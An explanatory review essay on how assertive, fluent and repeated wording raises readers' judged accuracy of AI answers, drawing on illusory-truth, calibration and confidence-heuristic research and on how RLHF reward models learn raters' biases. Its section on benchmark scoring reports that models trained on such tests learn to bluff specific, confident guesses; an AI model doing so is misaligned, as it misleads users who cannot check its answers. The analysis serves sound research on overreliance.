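# Assertiveness and Fluency as Cues That Inflate the Judged Accuracy of AI Answers

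## How people judge answers they cannot easily check

Assertive text sounds certain, whatever the writer knows, and fluent text is grammatical, well organised and polished. Readers use both qualities, along with length and detail, to judge whether a text is true, and they did so long before computers wrote prose. This matters more now because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently and assertively on almost any subject, even when they produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. It is still an open question how much the writing style alone makes readers think an answer is more accurate.

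For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested several chatbots on an obscure fact, the title of computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They ran the test in May 2025, and the chatbots did not search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year as 2002, at Carnegie Mellon University. Kalai did earn his doctorate there, but in 2001, and his dissertation is titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning".

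A chatbot could word the same wrong answer assertively or with hedges. The assertive version might be "Adam Kalai completed his dissertation, 'Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning', in 2002." The hedged version might be "I am not sure, but Adam Kalai probably completed his dissertation in 2002, and its title may be 'Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning'." Someone who knows Kalai's work or checks a library catalogue can find out that both are wrong. Other readers can judge only by the tone, the exact year, the grammar, and whether the title seems plausible for a machine learning researcher. Asking a second chatbot would help only a little. DeepSeek's model gave a different title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave another title and placed it at MIT in 2007. A reader who saw all three answers would know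 that at least two were wrong, but could not tell that all three were.

### Cues and their validity

In psychology, a cue is a feature that people use to infer something they cannot observe. The idea comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge sees a hidden quality only through imperfect signs. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the model to AI answers, where readers cannot directly observe how informative a response is and infer it from features such as length or layout.

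Cue validity is the strength of the real association between a cue and the quality it is used to judge, such as between a banana's colour and its ripeness. For choices between two options, *Explain To Decide* (2023), drawing on work by Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, defines it as the rate at which a cue picks the right option in cases where it distinguishes between the two. Suppose a reader sees 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and in each pair one answer sounds assertive and the other hedged. If the assertive answer is correct in 70 pairs, assertiveness has a validity of 0.7, and a reader with no other information does better to follow it than to guess. If it is correct in 50 pairs, following it is no better than guessing, and below 50 it is worse.

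The raw proportion of correct decisions doesn't show how many cases it is based on. A cue that was right in its only decision scores 1, the same as a cue that was right in all of 150. A Bayesian estimate, which starts from ignorance and is updated with each case, gives about 0.67 for the first and 0.99 for the second. Readers of AI answers are probably closer to the single case than they realise, because they seldom learn whether an answer they left unchecked was correct. They therefore have little chance to learn how well an assertive tone predicts accuracy.

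*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) takes from the same lens model the distinction between a cue's validity, or how well it actually tracks accuracy, and the weight a judge gives it. A reader can rely heavily on a worthless cue or ignore a good one. Relying on assertiveness works fairly well with people who hedge when they are unsure, which is the reasoning behind the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that a more confident speaker is more likely to be right. Whether the heuristic works for a language model depends on whether the model also hedges when its answer is unreliable.

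Kalai and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a confident tone indicates accuracy in AI answers. Developers mostly evaluate models with tests that award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero. A developer who optimises a model for such tests will therefore tend to get a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues add that bluffs are often specific, giving "September 30" where an honest answer would be some time in autumn. If so, a precise date is also a weaker sign of accuracy in an AI answer than in the work of a careful human writer, who has often checked the records.

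### A simple model of judged accuracy

Two quantities need separate names. Actual accuracy is whether an answer is correct, as experts, an answer key or a test settle it. Judged accuracy is how correct a reader takes the answer to be. A simple formula connects them:

judged accuracy = *a* × actual accuracy + *b* × style + noise

Judged accuracy is the reader's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the answer is correct. Actual accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Style is 1 for assertive wording and 0 for hedged wording, though it could also stand for length or polish. The coefficient *a* is the number of points by which the reader rates correct answers above wrong ones in the same style, and *b* is the number of points that assertive wording adds when the content stays the same. The formula leaves out the reader's starting level, which is the same for every answer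 and cancels in any comparison. Noise covers everything else, such as tiredness or a stray association, and averages out over many readers.

Knowledge raises *a*. For a reader who has never heard of Adam Kalai, *a* is close to zero on the dissertation question, because a true title would look no more convincing than a false one. Style therefore accounts for more of this reader's judgment than of an expert's, even if *b* is the same for both.

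The two wordings of the dissertation answer have the same actual accuracy, so any difference between their average ratings is *b*. The claim at issue is that *b* stays above zero when the content is fixed. This condition matters because style and accuracy can be correlated in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues fit a similar formula to people's ratings of real chatbot responses, modeling each rating as a weighted sum of text features plus noise, after allowing for the prompt, the model and the position on the screen. Their equation has no term for whether a response was true. If longer responses also happened to be more accurate, the weight on length would include some of the effect of accuracy, so they describe the weights as associations. To measure *b* as a causal effect, an experimenter has to vary the style on purpose.

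It is hard to change only the tone of an answer, since rewording often changes what it claims. If the hedged version of the dissertation answer had given the year as "around 2002", it would arguably have been right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they did not. Because these instructions might also change the number of real errors, they checked a subset of the outputs themselves. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept the chosen answer constant and varied the opening between "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure". The supporting reasons also changed in their longer versions, but the shortest versions contained only the statement of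 certainty and the answer, so they came close to changing only the tone.

A positive *b* is a mistake only when the reader gives the cue more weight than its validity warrants. A reader who lowers their estimate of an answer's accuracy because it says "probably" is using the word as intended. Polished grammar, by contrast, does not indicate how certain an answer is. It may raise judged accuracy partly through processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text.

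### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Summaries of this research tend to conflate the claims that style raises ratings, that style makes errors harder to notice, and that people prefer wrong answers to right ones. These claims differ a good deal in strength, and each needs its own experiment.

An experimenter can test whether style raises ratings by randomly assigning readers to see the same content in one of two styles and comparing the average scores. None of the answers need to be wrong. If readers rate overall quality rather than accuracy, a higher score for the assertive version may reflect a preference for its style without any change in what they believe about the facts.

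To show that style hides errors, a study needs answers in which experts have already located the errors, and readers who are asked to find them. It measures the error detection rate, which is the share of real errors that the readers notice. The study also needs correct answers, because without them a drop in detection is hard to interpret. Suppose readers of hedged answers accept 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so that their detection rate is 60%. If assertive wording raises these acceptance rates to 95% and 45%, readers miss more errors, but they have become more lenient towards all answers, and the gap between the two rates is still 50 points. If the rates are instead 90% and 60%, the gap has shrunk to 30 points and the wording has made errors harder to spot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this gap to measure how well a human checker distinguishes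 correct answers from wrong ones. In the formula, general leniency changes *b*, whereas a loss of the ability to spot errors means that *a* is smaller when the style is assertive, which the plain formula does not allow for.

The claim that people prefer wrong answers to right ones is the strongest of the three, and the other two can be true without it. With *a* at 20 points and *b* at 10, style raises ratings, but a correct hedged answer still beats a wrong assertive one by 10 points. The wrong answer wins on average only if *b* is larger than *a*. To test this, researchers need to have people choose directly between a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, with only the wrong one written assertively. They also need a control pair in which both answers share a style, because people sometimes choose a wrong answer for its content, for instance when it repeats a myth they already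 believe.

None of these designs measures overreliance, which is acting on an AI answer that is wrong. A reader may rate an answer highly and still check it before acting on it.

### Calibration and discrimination

"People trust AI too much" can also describe a problem with calibration or with discrimination. A reader is well calibrated when their confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so about 70% of the answers they give a 70% chance are right. Discrimination is the ability to rate correct answers higher than incorrect ones. In the invented example below, Ana and Ben estimate how likely each of ten AI answers is to be correct. Five of the ten are correct.

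| Answer | Correct? | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | Yes | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | Yes | 92% | 50% |
| 4 | Yes | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | No | 85% | 50% |
| 6 | Yes | 82% | 50% |
| 7 | No | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | No | 70% | 50% |
| 9 | No | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | No | 50% | 50% |
| **Average** | **50% correct** | **80%** | **50%** |

Ana trusts the answers far too much, giving them an average 80% chance of being correct when only half are. But she usually gives correct answers higher estimates than wrong ones. Ben's average estimate is exactly right, at 50%, but he cannot tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

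Steyvers and colleagues use standard measures of calibration and discrimination. To compute expected calibration error, they sort the estimates into bands, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. With bands 20 points wide, Ana's error is 0.30 and Ben's is 0. The measure ignores direction, so it does not show whether Ana trusts too much or too little. For discrimination, they use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ana orders 24 of the 25 such pairs in her table correctly, for an AUC of 0.96. All of Ben's pairs are ties, which by convention count as half, so his AUC is 0.5, the level of chance.

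If Ana accepted only answers that she rates above 86%, she would keep four of the five correct answers and none of the wrong ones, but no such rule can help Ben. Ana's error detection rate depends on her cutoff. If she marks everything below 75% as wrong, she catches three of the five errors. If she raises the cutoff to 83%, she catches four but also rejects a correct answer.

Style can damage either property. If all ten answers are assertive, a positive *b* raises every estimate by the same amount, so the order stays the same but the average is too high. If some are assertive and others hedged, regardless of which are correct, the order becomes less accurate too. Ana's one reversal, which put the wrong answer 5 above the correct answer 6, would result if answer 5 were worded assertively and answer 6 were hedged.

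In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) review ways to score people's confidence in their own judgments. They warn that researchers often conflate how confident people are overall with how well their confidence separates correct judgments from incorrect ones, and that simple correlations between confidence and correctness mix the two. They also note that the same person will seem better at telling correct judgments from incorrect ones on an easy task than on a hard one, so a comparison of two answer styles should use the same questions for both.

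Readers' average estimate of a model's accuracy can also be correct even when they miss many of its errors. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and readers accept 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. In every hundred answers, they accept 72 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so they correctly estimate the model's accuracy at 80% despite missing 8 of the 20 errors.

### How people rate AI answers, and what RLHF is

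Most evidence on these questions comes from a few kinds of rating. In crowd ratings, people recruited online score answers on a scale. In the dataset that Chen and colleagues analysed, participants scored each response from 1 to 100, with up to four models answering the same opening prompt. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to give each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important, and a different group to mark whether each answer contained a factual error, among other faults. In paired choices, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Overall scores and paired choices are preference ratings, which mix judged accuracy with helpfulness, tone and much else.

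Researchers measure actual accuracy with expert checks, which are slow and expensive, so they usually check only a sample. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. They concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased, but consider them a useful estimate of the true error rates. They also suggest that crowd ratings may be unreliable because annotators look for shortcuts, relying more on what they can see at a glance, such as fluency, than on what takes effort to check, such as facts.

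Developers also use preference ratings to train models to give answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems where a program can verify the result.

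A common form of reward model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each answer a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that people choose X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*<sub>X</sub> − *r*<sub>Y</sub>))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit people's choices, which show only which answer won. If an answer won because it was correct, *r* rises for correctness, and if it won because it sounded confident, *r* rises for sounding confident. The reward model therefore takes on something like the raters' own *a* and *b*. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective.

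## Why easily read statements seem truer

A reward model reproduces whatever swayed its raters, and people are swayed by how easily a sentence reads. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with single-sentence statements written by people. Their usual explanation is that readers notice when a text is easy to take in, usually as a vague feeling rather than a thought. When they are deciding whether the text is true, they treat that feeling as evidence, although it may come from the typeface or from having read the same sentence last week. They then rate the text as truer than they otherwise would have.

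### From an easy sentence to a belief

Schwarz and colleagues (2020) distinguish perceptual fluency, or how easily people can see a text, from how easily they can understand it. Perceptual fluency depends on such things as how long the text stays on the screen. Pale grey type is hard to see, and a clause with three negatives is hard to understand. Researchers can measure ease of reading by timing readers, without asking them about truth. In the experiments behind *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, people read questions faster when they had already seen them.

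Readers can use ease of reading to judge whether a claim is true, even though ease does not make it correct. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, lists what people consider when they evaluate a claim: whether it fits other things they know, whether it is consistent and plausible, whether evidence supports it, whether other people accept it, and whether the source is credible. A careful reader could check each of these, but a hurried reader can use ease to judge most of them, because a claim that fits what the reader already knows tends to read smoothly, and a claim that many people accept tends to sound familiar.

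Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) use the example of the claim that the liquid metal inside a thermometer is magnesium (it is mercury). People who aren't sure search their memory for related thoughts, such as which metals are liquid or what their chemistry teacher looked like, and probably look for signs that the claim is true. If that doesn't settle the matter, they may go by feeling. On this account, ease of reading should matter most when people don't know the answer, as nearly everyone would not if asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation.

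### Repetition

The oldest experiment in this line of research tested repetition, not prose style. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements about politics, sports and the arts was true or false. The statements were obscure enough that few college students would know the answers. Participants rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time and the rest new. Ratings of the repeated statements rose over the sessions, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

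Researchers measure the effect of repetition on judged truth in two ways. One compares a person's ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounters. The other compares ratings of repeated and new statements in the same test. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies and found an effect of about 0.39 standard deviations by the first method and about 0.5 by the second.

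Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, have since pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimate the effect at *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Here *g* is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. They corrected this estimate for small studies with null results, which seem to be missing from the literature. They judged only 43 of the 182 studies to be at low risk of bias, mostly because the others had not registered their analysis plans in advance, but the effect was not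 reliably different in those 43.

In this meta-analysis, repetition raised ratings of true statements by 0.46 and of false ones by 0.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. Repetition therefore acts mainly like *b* in the formula from the previous section. It makes people more willing to accept any statement they have seen before, with little sign that it makes them worse at telling true statements from false ones.

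The effect also depended heavily on what participants did during the first reading. When they read the statements passively, the later effect was 0.47. When they had to judge the truth of each statement during that reading, it fell to 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, whether given before the first reading or before the test. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging a statement early brings relevant knowledge to mind, so people rely less on ease of reading afterwards. They add that this protection seems to wear off after about two days.

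The effect of repetition was only 0.17 for news headlines. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 67 articles with 194,438 participants, Pfänder and Altay (2025) found that people rated true news as more accurate than fact-checked false news by 1.12 standard deviations, more than six times the effect of repeating a headline. The two figures come from different studies, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but they suggest that *a* is far larger than *b* for news. In trivia experiments, researchers usually choose statements that participants are unlikely to know, which keeps *a* small and gives repetition most of the influence it can have.

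### Print contrast and rhyme

Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but a person who has seen it before may also remember it, or half remember it and suppose that it came from a respectable source. To test the effect of ease separately, an experimenter has to make a statement easier to read without showing it to the reader beforehand.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used colour to vary how easy statements were to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Sixteen named well-known cities and sixteen named obscure ones, half of them in the wrong country. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out well against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stand out less. Participants judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance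 would predict, and the highly visible ones significantly more often than chance. Colour has no bearing on where a city is, so the experiment is good evidence that ease of reading alone can make a statement seem truer.

The contrast effect was small in this experiment, however, at *d* = 0.13, about a third of the size of the repetition effect. With an effect that size, the clearer statement would be judged truer about 54% of the time. An experiment that showed each reader one statement in one version would need roughly 930 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Reber and Schwarz could use fewer readers because each person judged many statements. An effect this small can appear in one study and not in another by chance alone, so a single study is weak evidence for or against it.

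*Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* examines the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, which is that a clear statement seems truer when it unexpectedly follows several that were hard to read. If so, the effect depends on the change in ease, and making a whole page uniformly clear would do little to make it seem truer.

Rhyme comes closer to writing style. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) used sayings about human behaviour that were unfamiliar to participants. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, they collected 30 rhyming sayings and made a second version of each by replacing the last word with a synonym, so that "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches". Coglode's *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are seen as more sincere*,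 a brief popular summary, reports a sample of 100 people. Participants judged the rhyming originals to be more accurate descriptions of how people behave than the altered versions. The advantage shrank when the experimenters cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic form from its meaning.

The caution makes this experiment useful for linking ease of reading to judged truth. People who notice that a pleasant feeling comes from the rhyme can partly discount it, which would be odd if rhyme made the content more convincing. But there is no established answer to whether sobriety conceals what alcohol reveals. A rhyming saying is also wittier, and some participants may have taken "accurate" to mean something like "well put". The result shows that form affects ratings of truth when meaning is nearly constant, but it can't show that rhyme leads anyone into a factual error.

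### Familiarity, ease or a learned rule

Researchers disagree about why these effects occur. Hasher and colleagues treated frequency itself as the cue. Bernstein (2005) points out that they did not frame their result in terms of processing fluency, which came later. On a familiarity account, people judge a claim truer because they recognise it, or feel that they do. On an ease account, anything that makes a statement easier to process, including repetition, raises its judged truth. The contrast experiment seems to favour the ease account, because nobody had seen the statements before.

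Text that is easy to see may seem truer because it feels familiar. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010) suggest that familiarity can raise a statement's perceived validity whether or not repetition produced it. Parks and Toth (2006) likewise found that people who rated a statement as more familiar also tended to rate it as truer, without any repetition in the experiment. High contrast could therefore work by giving readers a false sense that they have met the claim before, which makes it hard for experiments that vary contrast to separate the effect of easy reading from the effect of familiarity.

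Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to use ease of processing as a sign of truth because, in everyday life, true statements tend to be easier to process. If so, people should also be able to learn the opposite. He put participants through a learning phase in which the easy statements tended to be false, and afterwards they rated easy statements as less true, reversing the usual effect. In a further experiment, he taught participants the reversed rule with colour contrast, and the reversal carried over when he tested them with repeated statements.

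Neither a fixed link between ease and truth nor familiarity alone could produce this result. The transfer from colour to repetition also suggests that people respond to something common to both. But Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that the link between ease and truth is harder to reverse when the training uses repetition than when it uses colour contrast. This finding and the much larger size of the repetition effect make it likely that repetition does more than make a sentence easy to read.

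The referential theory, which Ye and colleagues discuss as a possible companion to the ease account, may also help explain the effect. It holds that a statement seems true when its ideas are coherently connected in memory, and that repetition strengthens those connections. This explains why repeating a statement doesn't make a second one seem truer if it uses the same ideas but contradicts the first. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* also points to several causes. It models a judgment as evidence that builds up until it reaches a "true" or a "false" boundary. People read repeated statements faster, leaned towards "true" from the start, and seemed to gather evidence for "true" more quickly, although this last difference appeared only when the analysis included reading time.

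Unkelbach's account seems the best explanation of why people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. On this account, they learned from experience that easily read statements tend to be true. But they learned this rule from text written by other people, and it is only as reliable as the link between ease and truth in the text they are now reading. A language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Readers could in principle unlearn the rule, as Unkelbach's participants did within a single experiment, but those participants had a training phase in which true and false statements looked reliably different. Someone who rarely finds out which chatbot answers were wrong gets no comparable training.

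### Whether knowledge protects

For a long time researchers assumed that repetition affects only people who don't know the answer. Fazio and colleagues tested this in 2015 by including statements that participants did know about, and found that repetition raised ratings of these as well. They went on to compare two models of how a person arrives at "true" or "false". Both use the same three probabilities. *K* is the chance that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the chance that they go by ease and answer "true", and *G* the chance that they say "true" when they are merely guessing. The models differ in the order of events. For a false statement:

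ease first: probability of answering "true" = *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

knowledge first: probability of answering "true" = (1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*]

In the ease-first model, a person who finds the statement easy answers "true" without consulting what they know. In the knowledge-first model, they rely on ease only when their knowledge doesn't provide an answer. The table uses invented values, with *G* at 0.5 and repetition raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.3.

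| False statement | Ease first | Knowledge first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows (*K* = 0), new | 55% say "true" | 55% |
| Nobody knows (*K* = 0), repeated | 65% | 65% |
| Nearly everyone knows (*K* = 0.9), new | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| Nearly everyone knows (*K* = 0.9), repeated | 33.5% | 6.5% |

The two models make the same predictions for people who know nothing about the subject, but they differ on well-known falsehoods, where repetition adds 19 points in one model and 1 point in the other.

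The ease-first model fitted the 2015 data better, and many people have concluded that knowledge offers no protection. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. In the original knowledge-first model, *F* and *G* appear only in the combination *F* + (1 − *F*)*G*, so different pairs of values fit the data equally well. The original comparison also assumed that knowledge helps as much with false statements as with true ones. That is doubtful, since a person who remembers that gliders have no engine will recognise a true statement about gliders more easily than they will refute a false one about helicopters. With both problems fixed, the two models did about equally well on seven existing data sets.

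New experiments then used statements for which the models make different predictions. In one, 198 online participants rated 60 statements for interest and then judged whether 120 statements, half of them repeats, were true. Repetition increased "true" answers by *d* = 0.37 for true statements and 0.25 for plausible false ones, but only 0.17 for absurd false ones. The knowledge-first model fit these answers well, but the ease-first model did not.

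A second experiment, with 126 students in Freiburg, made this somewhat less clear. Before judging statements such as "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", some participants read a hint, in this case that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. The hints made people much better at telling true statements from false ones, but the repetition effect stayed about the same size. The knowledge-first model again fit better than its rival, but this time neither fit well.

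So knowledge probably protects people more than the 2015 result suggested, but not completely, since even the absurd statements seemed slightly truer when repeated. The effect may be small partly because nearly everyone already answers "false", so a slight shift in belief changes few answers. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) has since put judgments from 59 studies and 12,249 participants into a common format, which should make it easier to test models like these on data from more than one laboratory. The dispute hardly matters for someone who can't check an AI answer, because both models predict the same thing when *K* = 0.

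### Long words and hard fonts

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, reports that a majority of undergraduates admitted to using more complicated vocabulary to seem intelligent. In three experiments, however, readers judged the writers of more complex versions of a text to be less intelligent, regardless of how good the original was. Ease of reading accounted for the difference. In a fourth experiment, he kept the words the same but used a font that was hard to read, which also lowered ratings of the author.

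In his fifth experiment, when the text was hard to read for an obvious and irrelevant reason, readers no longer held the difficulty against the author but overcorrected and rated the author higher. Like the caution in the rhyme study, this suggests that people use ease as evidence only when they don't know where it comes from.

These readers rated an author's intelligence, not the truth of a claim, so the experiments don't establish that plain wording makes an answer seem more accurate. Oppenheimer also studied needless complexity, whereas some difficult wording may suggest expertise. A medical answer that says "myocardial infarction" may be harder to read than one that says "heart attack" but still gain credit because doctors use the term. His results don't show whether ease of reading or apparent expertise has the stronger effect in such cases.

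Another expected benefit of hard-to-read text has failed to replicate. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported that people solved more trick maths problems in a hard-to-read font, supposedly because the difficulty made them think harder. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of problems solved. This is a reason to doubt that making AI answers less pleasant to read would make readers more critical of them.

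### From trivia to chatbot answers

The experiments above used trivia, sayings, headlines, essays and maths problems, not answers from a language model. Each step from ease of reading to belief is therefore an inference when applied to AI text, and some of these inferences are much safer than others.

Of the effects in this section, the repetition effect is the best established and the safest to apply to AI answers. Ye and colleagues note that it seems to appear regardless of the source of the information. It also survives rewording. The effect was 0.63 when the repeated statement kept only the meaning of the original and 0.36 when it was an exact repeat, but the first figure rests on just 16 estimates and the difference was not significant. A person who reads a false claim in a chatbot's answer and a paraphrase of it in another answer a few days later is in much the same position as the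 people whom Hasher and colleagues tested. The evidence applies less directly to repetition within one answer, as when a model states its conclusion at the top and again at the end, since most experiments put some time or another task between the two encounters.

Print contrast hardly varies between AI answers, because chatbots display all their answers in the same clean type. If polish affects judged accuracy by making answers easier to process, it must therefore do so by making them easier to understand, and the evidence in this section for that effect is thinner. Fluent writing is also not always easy to understand. An answer about contract law can be grammatical and well organised but still hard to follow for someone who doesn't know the terms.

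Length makes it hard to compare trivia studies directly with chatbot answers. Participants in a trivia study judge one sentence at a time, while a 300-word chatbot answer may make a dozen claims, one of them false, and readers usually form a single impression of the whole. Fluent writing might make all the claims seem truer, including the false one. But a longer text also gives readers more chances to notice something they know is wrong, and they may then read the rest more critically. The trivia experiments don't show which of these is more common, and length also affects how knowledgeable an answer seems.

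Henderson's systematic map of this literature, part of a doctoral thesis, gives a further reason for caution. All the studies took place at Western universities, and most used convenience samples and tested exact repetition of trivia in a single session. Participants had little at stake in the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax deadline has chosen the question, wants the answer, and already has some opinion of the chatbot.

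Hosking and colleagues also used hidden instructions to vary the complexity of model-written answers, but those instructions could have changed the claims as well as the wording. In a cleaner test, an editor would prepare an easy and a hard version of each chatbot answer that make exactly the same claims, and different readers would rate the truth of each version. The experimenter would also time the reading to confirm that the easy version was easier. If each reader gave one rating and the effect were as large as that of repetition, about 115 readers per version would be enough to detect it. If the effect were as small as that of print contrast, a study of that size would most likely miss it.

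## Why confident speakers are believed

People also judge a claim by how sure the speaker sounds, a habit called the confidence heuristic. Psychologists have studied it mostly with human advisers, such as witnesses, financial forecasters and partners in a guessing game. It is easier to defend than favoring claims printed in clear type, because people often do sound surer when they know more.

### When trusting confidence makes sense

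Take an adviser who is right 70% of the time. She sounds confident in 80% of her right answers and in 40% of her wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, she gives:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds confident | 56 | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| Sounds unsure | 14 | 18 | 32 | 44% |
| All answers | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |

A listener who knows nothing about the subject should therefore believe her confident answers more than her unsure ones. He can also combine her answers with his own guesses. Suppose his guesses are right 60% of the time, however she sounds. If he uses her answer when she sounds confident and his own guess when she doesn't, he will be right about 75% of the time, more often than either of them would be alone.

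The 82% figure depends on how much more often she sounds confident when she is right (80%) than when she is wrong (40%). This 2:1 ratio doubles the odds that a confident answer is right, from 70:30 to 140:30. If she sounded confident in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the ratio would be close to 1, and a confident answer would be right only about 71% of the time. If she sounded confident in every answer, the figure would fall to 70%. She would know as much as before, but a listener who still expected her confident answers to be right 82% of the time would overrate each one by 12 points. He could also no longer use her hesitations to decide when to rely on his own guess, so he would be right 70 times in 100 instead of 75.

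Eyewitness evidence shows that confidence can indicate accuracy in a high-stakes setting. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that witnesses who are highly confident when they first identify a suspect are surprisingly accurate, provided that the police test them properly, and that first identifications made with low confidence are prone to error. The value of a witness's confidence therefore depends on how and when the police obtain it.

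### Confidence as a way to share knowledge

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), the theory assumes that people express beliefs with a confidence proportional to how sure they are, and that listeners find more confident statements more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen showed that if both assumptions hold, and the speakers want the same outcome but have different information, the heuristic reliably leads them to the best joint decision.

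Pulford and colleagues give the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava has heard from her sister that one restaurant is much better, and Ben has heard nothing about either. It makes sense for Ben to go along with Ava's more confident preference, even if she never mentions her sister.

In their experiments, Pulford and colleagues paid each member of a pair 40p if both chose the right option, 20p if both chose the same wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed. Suppose there are two options, and Ava's evidence points to the right one 90% of the time, while Ben's does so only 50% of the time. If each follows their own evidence, they earn an average of 19p each. If both follow Ben, they earn 30p, because they always agree. If both follow Ava, they earn 38p. By comparing their confidence, they can tell whom to follow without explaining their evidence.

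The proof applies only to people with common interests. A used-car dealer who assures a customer that a car will last another five years may well know more about it than the customer does, but the customer has little reason to believe him, because he gains from the sale whether or not the car lasts.

### When confidence persuades

Pulford and colleagues tested both assumptions together in three experiments. In the first, 56 undergraduates worked in pairs to identify a suspect. Each partner had a computer-made likeness of the kind police build from witness descriptions, and both looked at the same nine photographs. They could talk for up to two minutes but could not see each other's likeness. In the key trials, one partner's likeness closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other's resembled none.

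Partners with strong evidence reported more confidence (70 out of 100) than those with weak evidence (57). In 61% of trials, the pair agreed on the face that the strong evidence pointed to. They agreed on another face in 32% and disagreed in the rest. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with the weak likenesses chose the right face only 7% of the time. People with weak likenesses who talked to a better-informed partner chose it 60% of the time. Partners with weak evidence also had a small influence on those with strong evidence, who chose the right face 73% of the time alone and 66% after talking.

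In the second experiment, pairs drawn from 82 participants judged geometric shapes instead of faces, deciding which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. The partner with strong evidence prevailed in 86% of trials and the partner with weak evidence in 8%. Pulford and colleagues suggest that people rely more on confidence when reasons are hard to put into words, since partners had argued at length about ears and hairstyles but had little to say about the size of a shape. That is plausible, but the shape task was also easier and offered two options instead of nine, so comparing the two experiments can't confirm it.

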